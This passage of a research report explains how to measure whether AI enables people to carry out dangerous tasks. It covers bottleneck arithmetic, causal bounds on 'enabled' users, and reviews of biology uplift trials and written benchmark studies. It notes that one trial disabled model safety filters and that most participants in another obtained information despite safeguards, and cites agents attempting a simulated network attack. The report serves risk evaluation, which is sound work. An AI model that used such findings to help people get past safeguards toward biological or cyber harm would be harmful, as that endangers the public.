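Raising both methods' success rates to 70% increases the chance of completing the stage to 91%, a gain of only 1.2-fold. In a five-stage task with two such methods at every stage, the overall chance of success would rise from 24% to 62%, or 2.6-fold.

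If a person has no chance of completing the fifth step even with AI, their overall chance of success is zero, however much AI helps with the other four. Suppose instead that the chance at the fifth step is 1%, and AI raises the chance at each of the other four from 50% to 70%. The overall chance increases 3.8-fold, but only from about six successes per 10,000 people to 24. An AI system that did nothing for the first four steps but raised the fifth from 1% to 50% would produce about 310. Knowing whether AI helps at the bottleneck step is therefore more useful for estimating enablement than knowing how much it helps on average.

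AI agents can get better at the steps of a task before they can complete the whole task. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for agents that attempted a 32-step practice attack on a simulated company network without a human user. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed 11 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16. Neither completed the whole attack, in 15 and ten attempts respectively, so counting only full completions would have shown no progress between them. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both released in April 2026, completed it in two and six of their ten attempts respectively.

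The bottleneck argument has an exception, because AI can help people past a difficult step by giving them time for more attempts, even if it doesn't improve their chance at each one. Suppose a task has to be finished in ten weeks, the easy steps take eight weeks, and each attempt at the difficult step takes one week and succeeds 10% of the time. That leaves time for two attempts, which give a 19% chance of success. If AI cuts the easy steps to two weeks, there is time for eight attempts and the chance rises to 57%. Saving time on routine work helps with any bottleneck that people can get past by trying repeatedly. If the chance per attempt is zero, or the materials allow only one attempt, the extra weeks don't help.

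So far the steps have been independent, meaning that someone who passes the first step is no more likely than anyone else to pass the second. But people differ in skill, and someone who is good at one step is often good at the next. In the third row of the table below, half the people have an 80% chance of passing each step without AI, and the other half have a 20% chance. AI raises these chances to 95% and 45%, so the average at each step still rises from 50% to 70%. In the last row, each person either passes every step or fails every step.

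| Five steps, each rising from 50% to 70% on average (illustrative) | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 3.1% | 16.8% | 5.4 | 13.7 |
| Independent, but a sixth step is always failed | 0% | 0% | Undefined | 0 |
| Skilled and unskilled halves | 16.4% | 39.6% | 2.4 | 23.2 |
| Each person passes all or fails all | 50% | 70% | 1.4 | 20.0 |

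Correlated skill reduces the multiplication from 5.4-fold to 2.4-fold with two levels of skill, and to 1.4-fold in the extreme case. But it also makes success without AI much more common, because the skilled people tend to pass every step. In this example, AI adds more successes per 100 people when skill is correlated.

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring each step only among people who passed the previous ones. Multiplying those rates gives exactly the overall success rate, whether or not skill is correlated across steps. Murray and colleagues therefore asked their experts for the chance of success at each stage given success at the stage before, though the experts still had to imagine how skilled the remaining attackers were. Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances in the same way in their model of cyber attacks, but they acknowledge that this neglects correlation between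 stages and doesn't adjust the chance at each stage for the attacker's skill.

### Data that would separate the two effects

The most direct solution is to continue the trial until new successes have almost stopped, and to record the date of each one. In the illustrative example, this would take at least 32 weeks instead of eight. Trials of that length are expensive, and people drop out of them. The AI system would probably also be out of date by the end, and participants assigned to work without AI would have to avoid it for most of a year.

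Participants also need to be able to try again. Suppose everyone in one group has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, while in another group one person in ten always succeeds and the rest always fail. Both groups have a 10% success rate after one attempt, but after ten attempts the rate is 65% in the first group and still 10% in the second. Researchers who allow only one attempt therefore can't distinguish unreliable people from incapable ones, however long the trial lasts. They could if they allowed unlimited attempts and counted them, as long as the number of attempts is also realistic for the task outside the trial.

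Giving each person a second, equally difficult task can replace some of the waiting. Zhao uses this idea for AI agents, where one attempt per task can't separate a changing risk of failure from differences between tasks, but repeated attempts at the same task can under certain assumptions. Applied to people, it separates the two imaginary AI systems within the eight-week limit. Each system gives a 16% success rate on any one task. With the faster system, 20% of people are able to succeed and each of them has an 80% chance of finishing in time, so 12.7% of people finish both tasks. With the other system, 29% are able to succeed but each has only a 55% chance of finishing in time, so 8.8% finish both. Researchers can then calculate p directly:

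p = (share who finish one task)² / (share who finish both)

This gives 0.16² / 0.127 ≈ 0.20 for the faster system and 0.16² / 0.088 ≈ 0.29 for the other. Detecting the difference between 12.7% and 8.8% would take just under 1,000 users of each system, compared with the 6,900 needed at week 4.

The calculation assumes that everyone who can succeed works at the same speed, and that finishing the first task has no effect on the second. The latter assumption is harder to defend for people than for AI agents, which can start each attempt with no memory of the last. A person who finishes the first task has usually learned something that helps with the second. This increases the share who finish both and makes p look smaller than it is, so researchers could mistake enablement for a speed-up.

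## What a controlled trial can show about newly enabled users

A controlled trial compares groups because nobody can observe the same attempt by the same person with and without AI. This comparison measures the average gain, but not the number of enabled users, because AI can also make people fail. For example, a clerk who would have succeeded with a tutorial may instead spend a month trying to repair a faulty program that a chatbot wrote.

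Every participant belongs to one of four types:

- people who succeed with or without AI
- people who succeed only with AI, who are the enabled users
- people who succeed only without AI
- people who fail with or without AI

Let p1 be the success rate of the group with AI and p0 the success rate of the group without it. Random assignment gives both groups roughly the same mix of types. People who succeed either way add equally to both rates, so subtracting one rate from the other leaves

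p1 − p0 = share who succeed only with AI − share who succeed only without AI

A gain of ten percentage points could therefore mean that AI enabled 10% of people and hindered nobody, or that it enabled 30% and hindered 20%. The two rates can't distinguish these cases, but they do limit the possibilities. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the limits for any cause and effect that are each either present or absent. Applied to AI and success, they are

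max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ share enabled ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

The share of users enabled by AI can't be smaller than the gain in success rate, because the gain equals the share enabled minus the share hindered. It also can't be larger than the share who succeed with AI or the share who fail without it, because every enabled user would succeed with AI and fail without it. Tightening these limits requires further assumptions or data.

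### Between 14% and 45%

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 68.8% of the 77 participants with AI completed a cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the 76 without it. The enabled share is therefore between about 14% and 45%. The table shows three mixes of people, each of which would produce both rates.

| Per 100 participants | AI hinders nobody | Results with and without AI are unrelated | AI hinders as many as possible |
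|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed either way | 55 | 38 | 24 |
| Succeed only with AI | 14 | 31 | 45 |
| Succeed only without AI | 0 | 17 | 31 |
| Fail either way | 31 | 14 | 0 |

These limits treat the two rates as exact, which they aren't with so few participants. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −2 to 29 percentage points, so the enabled share could be close to zero. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) addresses how many participants such estimates need. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives about 710 people in each group to estimate the lower limit to within five percentage points. But the gap between the limits of 14% and 45% would remain even if the whole population took part.

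Tian and Pearl define the probability of necessity, which here is the chance that a person who succeeded with AI would have failed without it. Dividing both limits by the success rate with AI gives 0.136 / 0.688 ≈ 20% and 0.447 / 0.688 ≈ 65%, so between about 20% and 65% of the people who completed the task with AI needed it.

Courts face the same problem when they decide whether a chemical caused somebody's illness. They have often required evidence that exposure more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is conservative. If the risk more than doubles, the exposure was necessary in more than half of cases, but that may also be true when the risk rises by less. AI raised success at the cell-growing task only 1.25-fold, but the probability of necessity could still be 65%.

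For forecasting misuse, it is more useful to know what fraction of the people who would fail without AI would succeed with it. Tian and Pearl call this the probability of sufficiency. In the cell-growing task, 44.7% of people without AI failed, and AI would enable at least 13.6% of everyone, so it would have been enough for at least 30%, and possibly all, of those who failed.

Each of these ranges shrinks to a single number if AI never makes anyone fail who would otherwise have succeeded. The enabled share then equals the gain, 14%, and the probability of necessity is 20%. Epidemiologists often make the equivalent assumption that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone. The assumption is less safe for AI because chatbots frequently recommended the wrong materials in another task in the same trial, and a novice may not notice such a mistake. But participants with AI could ignore it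 and use the internet like everyone else. It would be surprising if AI had hindered anything like 31% of them, so the true enabled share is probably nearer to 14% than to 45%.

An enabled user also isn't necessarily someone for whom the task was infeasible, because some people who fail without AI are just unlucky. Suppose every participant had a 55% chance of success without AI and a 69% chance with it, and the two outcomes were independent. AI would then enable 31 people in 100, as the middle column of the table shows, although the task was feasible for all of them at the 5% level and even at the 50% level.

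### Designs that narrow the range

Background information about participants can narrow the range without assuming that AI is harmless. *Causes of Effects* studies how to do this using participants' characteristics and a diagram of what influences what. Suppose half the participants are good with their hands, and their success rate rises from 90% to 95% with AI, while the rate for the other half rises from 20.6% to 42.6%. The overall rates are the same as in the cell-growing task. But the enabled share is between 5% and 10% in the first half and between 22% and 42.6% in the second, so the upper limit for everyone falls from 45% to 26%. This works only if researchers measure something that predicts success well.

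A third group of participants who may choose whether to use AI also helps. Suppose that 80% of them choose it, and that the results as shares of the whole group are as follows:

| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chose AI | 65% | 15% |
| Chose to work without AI | 10% | 10% |

In total, 75% succeeded, which is more than the 68.8% who succeed when everyone has AI. Some people must therefore do better without it. At least 75% of people can succeed either with AI or without it, and only 55.3% can succeed without it, so AI enables at least 20%. The people it hinders must be among the 15% who chose AI and failed or the 10% who succeeded without it. They make up at most 25% of people, and adding that to the gain of 13.6% gives an upper limit of about 39% for the enabled share. This narrows the range from between 14% and 45% to between 20% and 39%. The calculation assumes that having a choice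 doesn't change how hard people work. *Probabilities of Causation* (2022), a later paper with the same main title as Tian and Pearl's, studies how much data on people's own choices can be expected to narrow the limits.

In a crossover trial, everyone works both with and without AI. Ten participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues alternated between the two on successive tasks. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in talent between groups. But nobody can do the same task for the first time twice, so researchers need several equally difficult tasks. Someone who succeeds with AI on one task and fails without it on another may have been lucky or may have found the first task easier. Adding a group that does both tasks without AI would show how often this happens. People may also use what they learned with AI when they later work without it, which makes the uplift look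 too small. Researchers can check for this by randomising the order.

Another option is to give people who succeeded with AI a new task of the same difficulty and ask them to do it without AI. The share who fail is a rough estimate of the share who needed AI the first time. Learning makes this estimate too low, and bad luck or boredom makes it too high. People who succeeded without AI should therefore do a second task too. If 40% of the AI users and 10% of the others fail the second task, about ten of the 40 percentage points, or a quarter of the AI users' failures, probably have nothing to do with losing the AI.

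The most direct test of enablement starts with people who have already failed. Researchers could let everyone try without AI, then randomly give AI to half of those who fail and only more time to the other half. Suppose 40% of the people with AI then succeed, compared with 10% of the others. By the formula, AI enabled between 30% and 40% of this group, a much narrower range than in the cell-growing task. Waiting for people to fail makes the trial longer and more expensive, and some will drop out before the second stage.

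### When almost nobody succeeds

When few people succeed, the ratio of success rates between groups is nearly useless. In Hong and colleagues' trial, four of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

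The enabled share is between 0% and 5.2%, since AI can't have enabled more people than succeeded with it. Allowing for sampling error raises the upper limit to about 13%. The probability of necessity, however, could be anything from 0% to 100%. The trial therefore shows that AI didn't enable a large share of participants, but it doesn't show whether the four who succeeded with AI needed it.

If nobody could succeed without AI, everyone who succeeded with it would be an enabled user, and no further assumption would be necessary. Observing no successes doesn't prove this, though. If a person's chance of success is p, the chance that 76 people all fail is

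(1 − p)^76

If each person had a 3.9% chance of succeeding without AI, the chance that all 76 would fail would still be about 5%. Zero successes among 76 people would therefore be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of about 4%. The rule of three gives nearly the same upper limit, about 3/n when nobody in a group of n succeeds. Among 100,000 similar novices, a 4% success rate would mean that 4,000 could do the task without AI.

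A rate of 4% is also an average, which the group would have if four fifths of its members had a 5% chance each and the rest had none. So zero successes among 76 people doesn't establish that the task was infeasible for most of them at the 5% level. With no successes among 300 people, the upper limit would fall to 1%, and at most a fifth of the group could have a 5% chance.

A trial has to be very large to detect a small change in a low success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, which raises the number to about 3,900 per group. The median sample size in the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their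 interviewees was 110.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues against aiming for statistical power. After trying their protocol on volunteers, the researchers concluded that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, and that a good study should describe in detail how AI changes what people do. They add that regulators don't currently face a yes-or-no decision that depends on a single result. Detailed description is a good way to find out which step stops people and whether AI gets them past it. But estimating how many people become able to do something still requires success rates, which a handful of closely observed volunteers can't provide.

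### The comparison group

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers be able to state a finding in one sentence that includes the population, the task, the AI, the comparison and the study period. For the cell-growing task, the sentence could read: "Among adults with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, access to mid-2025 chatbots raised the completion rate by 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly −2 to 29) over eight weeks, compared with internet access without AI." Changing any of these parts could have changed the result.

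The choice of baseline can change the result more than any other choice. Suppose the clerk has a 5% chance of writing his program with the internet alone, 50% with last year's AI system and 65% with a new one. The new system's uplift is 60 points over the internet and 15 points over last year's AI. Someone deciding whether to release the new system needs the 15-point figure if last year's system will stay available. The 60-point figure shows how much AI as a whole has changed the clerk's chances. Using only the latest AI as the baseline also risks what one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called a "boiling frog" problem. Four successive systems could each add 15 points without causing alarm, although together they add 60. A trial would give both figures if it had three groups, one using the internet alone, one an earlier AI and one the new AI.

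Help from other people also belongs in the baseline if participants would normally have it. Hong and colleagues let the comparison group read online forums but not post questions, and blocked email and messaging. These limits overstate the uplift for someone who has an expert friend. They are more reasonable for dangerous tasks, where asking other people for help is risky.

If people in the comparison group secretly use AI, the measured uplift is too small. Suppose the true success rates are 10% without AI and 40% with it. If a fifth of the comparison group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the group given it, the comparison group's success rate rises to 16%, and the measured gain falls from 30 points to 24. Even one such person can hide the fact that AI made a task feasible. If nobody can do the task without AI, but one of 76 people in the comparison group secretly uses it and succeeds,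 some novices will appear able to do the task unaided.

Researchers can correct for cheating by dividing the measured gain by the difference between the groups in the share of people who used AI. In the example, everyone in one group and 20% of the other used AI, so the corrected gain is 24 / 0.8 = 30 points. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends this only as a check, with the uncorrected comparison as the main result. The correction requires knowing who cheated and assuming they gained as much as others. Removing people who cheated from the analysis is riskier, because they may be unusually ambitious or stuck.

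Preventing cheating is better than correcting for it. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested restricting laptops, blocking websites, keeping the groups apart so they can't swap tips, and offering an amnesty after the study so people can admit to using AI without losing their pay. Hong and colleagues used blocked devices and separate rooms, and only four of the 76 people assigned to work without AI reported using it, all occasionally. Excluding those four didn't change any conclusion.

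### The participants

A trial of "novices" may include people who are well on the way to becoming experts. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience, but about half of their sample were undergraduates in biological subjects. Such people are more likely to succeed without AI, which leaves fewer for AI to enable. They may also be better at spotting its mistakes, which would increase the uplift. The direction of the bias is therefore hard to predict. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, however, testing whether uplift differs between two kinds of people takes about four times as many participants as testing whether there is any uplift.

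Seven of the 16 studies in Paskov and colleagues' interviews were partly about worst-case misuse by an attacker. Researchers can't recruit attackers, so they recruit students and professionals, who have different motives and don't risk arrest. A determined attacker would probably get further than a paid volunteer both with and without AI. The trial understates the uplift if success without AI stays near zero however hard people try, and overstates it if extra effort is enough to succeed without AI. Paying people for success motivates them more realistically, but it also tempts the comparison group to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the participants in their written tasks by the hour, with no reward for performance, and cite this as a reason to think that few of them cheated. A success bonus probably works best when researchers also control the devices.

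Participants always know whether they have AI, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. Those who have it may work harder because they expect to succeed, and those who don't may get discouraged. Either effect would make the uplift look larger. Researchers can hide who used AI from the graders, as Hong and colleagues did, but not from the participants. By logging participants' hours and attempts, they can at least check whether one group tried harder.

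Poor prompting has the opposite effect, and is probably why Zhang and colleagues' novices often scored lower than the AI models they were using. It is a bias if the question is whether to release a model that people will use for years and learn to use better, but not if the question is what people can do with AI today. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that people often conflate these two questions. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training before assigning them to groups. A trial could instead train only half of the AI users, which would show how much the training adds. Encouraging people to use AI more may not help, since the heavier users in Hong and colleagues' trial were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

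### The task and the AI system

For ethical reasons, trials of dangerous skills use harmless tasks. They also tend to leave out parts of the work. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory, so participants didn't have to obtain materials or set one up. Leaving out such steps makes success more common in both groups than it would be outside the trial. It exaggerates the uplift if AI doesn't help with the missing steps, and understates it if AI would have helped most with those steps. Zhang and colleagues think they reduced the possible uplift in one task by giving everyone the scientific paper behind it, because AI might have helped participants find it.

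A trial also covers only one way of reaching a goal, so AI that doesn't help with that one may still help with others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring five things separately: finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure. The review also warns against comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratories. The interviewees also suggested asking specialists before a trial how well its tasks represent the real ones, and recording what each possible result would imply. This makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

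Hong and colleagues also turned off the filters that AI companies use to block dangerous requests. If those filters worked, the result overstates what an ordinary user of the public products could have done at the time. It is closer to what someone could achieve with a model that has no such protection. Zhang and colleagues' participants used models with safeguards, and 89.6% reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends testing both versions, and the difference between them would show how much the safeguards achieve. However, models with safeguards have sometimes scored higher than versions without them, possibly because the additional training that stops a model from refusing also makes it less capable.

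Finally, the AI system can change during a trial. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, although its name hadn't changed. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between the groups is still fair, but the result applies to a mixture of systems. AI companies could prevent this by guaranteeing researchers access to a fixed version. Hong and colleagues instead added new models as they came out, which is more realistic but makes it unclear which model produced the result.

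Even a fixed version is soon out of date. Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. A finding of little or no uplift from an older model is weak evidence about a much better one, while a finding of substantial uplift is likely to remain true as long as the baseline stays the same. Reusing the same tasks and procedures would make a trial cheaper to repeat. Ordinary work can be studied faster, because companies often introduce AI tools to a few departments or customers at a time. If the order has nothing to do with skill or enthusiasm, researchers can compare people who already have the tool with people who are still waiting for it, using the current model and the work they would be doing anyway.

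## Trials with novices and experts in biology

In biology trials, AI has raised people's scores on several written tests three- to fivefold, but it has had a much smaller effect, if any, on what beginners achieve in a wet lab (a laboratory for physical work with biological or chemical materials). In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial, by Hong and colleagues. In this trial, 153 novices each had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. Three of these formed the "core sequence": growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Building a virus from its genetic sequence requires all three skills.

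Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

| Task | Succeeded without AI (76 people) | Succeeded with AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
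| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the others. This difference is significant, but it is one of several comparisons and leaves out people who dropped out after they knew which group they were in.

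### Nine people who finished

Only nine people completed the core sequence, five without AI and four with it. As Active Site points out, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before starting on the virus, so everyone who succeeded with the virus had completed both tasks. If success with the virus had been unrelated to success at assembling DNA, about two people in each group would have completed all three tasks (0.12 × 0.18 × 76 ≈ 1.6 without AI and 0.18 × 0.16 × 77 ≈ 2.2 with it). The actual numbers were higher, probably because the same few capable people passed one task after another. Such people are also the most likely to succeed without AI.

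Five novices, about one in 15 of those using the internet but no AI, completed the core sequence, given a stocked laboratory and 156 paid hours. This matters for the question of feasibility because researchers had disagreed widely before the trial about what novices could do unaided, according to a post by one of the trial's co-authors for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. However, the novices did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project, so even the nine people who completed the sequence had not built a virus from scratch.

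The trial was too small to reliably detect a benefit from AI at success rates this low. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the 6.6% they observed without AI, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%. The chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%, was 73%.

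Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimated ratio is 1.32, even though slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it. This estimate is above one because the model assumes that AI has similar effects on the different tasks, so the better results for other tasks raise the estimate for the sequence. That assumption is questionable, since the chatbots gave useful instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. The researchers also chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that few people had finished. Still, the upper end of the interval makes a very large average effect of mid-2025 models unlikely.

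### Six days earlier

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from growing cells, where the AI group needed fewer attempts and succeeded about six days earlier. The six days are a difference in average time to success, not the gap between typical finishers with and without AI. The average counts people who never succeeded as if they had worked until the last day, so it falls when more people succeed, even if nobody works faster. If the additional 14 successes per 100 people came three weeks before the end, they alone would account for 0.14 × 21 ≈ 3 of the six days.

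Part of the apparent speed-up may therefore reflect more people succeeding within eight weeks. Participants also worked on several tasks at once, so an earlier finish may partly reflect which task they chose to do first. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in time for the other tasks or the core sequence.

People with AI also got further through the tasks they did not finish. When Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group had completed every step except the last step of DNA assembly. The results for the 22 steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. In a model that accounts for this, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further ranges from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

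Getting further by the last day could reflect either a speed-up or enablement, because the trial ended before anyone could see who would have finished later. The trial therefore gives moderate evidence of a speed-up at one task and weaker evidence of faster progress elsewhere. It doesn't establish whether AI enabled anyone to complete the core sequence, since the share of participants who did so only because of AI could be anywhere from zero to about 13%.

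*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller trial that points in a similar direction. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task that takes three days. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it got through all three days. If AI had no effect, random assignment would still give the AI group a lead at least this large about a quarter of the time.

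After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had succeeded, and a laboratory test confirmed the protein for three and two of them, respectively. The AI group's lead had shrunk, which is what a speed-up would produce, but with five people in each group this could easily be chance. Specialists gave hints to anyone who got stuck, which probably helped some people succeed who would otherwise have failed. The researchers concluded that the task was too easy to show much uplift.

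### Novices who outscore experts on paper

The results are very different when people only have to write answers. Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave novices questions and computer tasks from eight benchmarks. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The study describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but the figure appears to be an odds ratio, which is how the study labels its confidence interval. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 5% accuracy means odds of 0.053. Multiplying these by 4.16 gives 0.219, or about 18% accuracy, whereas a 4.16-fold rise in accuracy itself would have given 21%. Novices with AI were therefore about three and a half times as accurate, which is still a large effect.

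The groups were small. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, and 47 people with scientific or technical training did the longer computer tasks, usually one each. Each of the ten answered many questions, so the study measures their accuracy fairly precisely, but their results are a weaker guide to how other novices would do.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical questions about virology lab problems, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it. Experts using the internet scored 22%. On a similar test about human pathogens, AI raised novices' scores from 10% to 41%, and experts scored 31%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The exception was molecular biology, where experts scored 33% and novices with AI scored 25%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have done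 better with more time.

These gains look more like new abilities than speed-ups, because participants without AI were not slowly approaching the same result, at least within the hours they had. Zhang and colleagues recorded participants' best answers at regular intervals. Scores with AI rose over time on most benchmarks, while scores without AI barely improved.

But the new ability is unreliable. A project that needed correct answers to five questions like those on the virology test, with no way of checking them, would still fail more than 99% of the time. Participants also could not easily tell which answers to trust. When novices with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without AI.

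The best model working alone scored 49% on the molecular biology test, while novices with AI scored 25%. Most participants tried to verify what the models told them, but those who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some participants may have replaced the models' correct answers with wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test, novices with AI scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. This result is less certain because a few participants had found the test's questions online.

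AI made no measurable difference on a longer virology task, where novices scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Everyone had received the underlying scientific paper for this task. A mistake in the instructions and some model refusals also affected it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers a task closer to a complete piece of work, writing a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with those who had only the internet. The institute did not publish the two success rates with this figure. They could have risen from 1% to 4.5%, or from 50% to 82%. In the first case, the task would still be infeasible for most people at the 5% level, and in the second, it was already feasible without AI.

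The institute also assesses whether protocols written by AI are feasible. Models grade them on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that something essential is missing, and the institute then tests selected protocols in a laboratory. Writing a good protocol may be a bottleneck for some beginners, and AI clearly helps with that, but they would still have to carry out the protocol.

### Do experts gain more?

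Experts can ask more precise questions and are more likely to notice wrong answers. For the same reason, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices do. But experts have less to gain on tasks they can already do.

Early trials found little uplift for anyone. The review describes an OpenAI evaluation of GPT-4 with 100 participants, half of them with PhDs and half of them students. It found at most a mild and statistically insignificant gain in the accuracy of written answers about creating biological threats. The experts gained 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students 0.25, but these effects are so uncertain that the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The research organisation RAND ran an exercise in which teams planned hypothetical attacks, and found no significant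 difference between plans made with and without AI.

A trial with newer models found a larger benefit from AI. Anthropic described it in the 2026 Claude Mythos Preview system card, the safety document it published with the model. Reportedly, 33 participants with doctoral-level training in biology scored 0.64 out of 1 on written tasks with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. Even the best plans were reportedly not fully workable.

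These scores don't separate the two forms of uplift. A biologist who scored 0.37 might have reached 0.64 with another week of reading, in which case AI saved her a week. Or AI might have filled a gap outside her speciality that she could not have filled herself. If nobody produced a workable plan, then AI didn't enable anyone in the trial to complete the whole planning task, although the remaining gaps were smaller.

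There appears to be no published laboratory trial with experts. So no published trial seems to have made the most useful comparison, which is between a novice who lacks every skill and a trained biologist who lacks one, both working on the same task. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run than those with novices, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

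### Why better answers did not produce better results

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities. Novices in the Active Site trial could use o3 and several comparable models, but they did no better at assembling DNA than people without AI.

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily put into words. An experienced biologist can recognize unhealthy cells by sight and handle cells without contaminating them. A chatbot can describe both skills, but a novice still needs practice to acquire them. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This fits the explanation, because videos can show techniques that text can only describe.

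Tacit knowledge was less of a barrier than the researchers had expected. They had thought growing cells would be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices without AI managed it. Assembling DNA involves much more planning on a computer, which a chatbot should be able to help with, but fewer than a fifth of the novices succeeded, whether or not they had AI.

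Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for the reason in the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, studied the 60 people with AI who had requested materials for assembling DNA. According to the notebooks, 33 of them used the right materials in their final attempt, and 29 of those also used the right method. The original analysis had recorded 56 as choosing correctly, and because only 12 of those succeeded, poor manual technique had looked like the main problem. But many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of which were right.

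The success rate among people who had a chance of succeeding was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, rather than 12 out of 56, or 21%. More than half of those who requested materials and failed had gone wrong before they began the physical work of their last attempt, often after incorrect advice from a model. The 41% may overstate the group's practical skill, because people who choose the right materials are probably more careful in the laboratory too. The models' weakness at this stage also matches the UK institute's tests of AI working alone, in which models could find DNA sequences but struggled to design a complete construct.

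It is hard for a novice to notice such mistakes. In the trial, people with AI requested their first materials sooner than those without it, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. Between the second and eighth weeks, their belief that AI was helping them declined, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

Participants may also have gotten worse answers than the models could have given. Four in ten of those with AI never uploaded a picture, although a photograph would have let a model comment on what was in front of them. But people who uploaded more pictures were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and neither were those who used AI more overall. By contrast, the UK institute reports that in its internal studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. It gives no figures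 or comparison group for this, and people who ask more questions may simply be more persistent.

Benchmarks themselves are another possible cause. Experts write most of the questions and include technical terms and relevant details that a beginner would leave out. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks, argues that tests built from images in scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous results of ordinary laboratory work.

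The gap between the two kinds of study looks larger than it is because they measure success differently. A written test can count hundreds of separate answers, while the core sequence gives one yes-or-no result per person after eight weeks, and failing any step makes it a no. As an odds ratio, the rise from 55% to 69% for growing cells is about 1.8, compared with 4.16 for the written and computer tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study. The laboratory effect was smaller even on the task where AI seemed to help most, but the gap is narrower than "fourfold uplift" against "no uplift" suggests.

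### Two readings of the Active Site trial

The result may mean that beginners can't turn a chatbot's knowledge into laboratory work, and that benchmark scores therefore greatly exaggerate the danger. It surprised biologists and experienced forecasters, who had predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it. METR concludes that the risk at the time was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, and reports that several people lowered their estimates.

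The other reading is that the trial shows what mid-2025 models could do for people still learning to use them. On this view, much of the failure came from bad advice, which better models can correct even if users' manual skills don't improve. Rodriguez and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. They expect trials with newer models to show more uplift.

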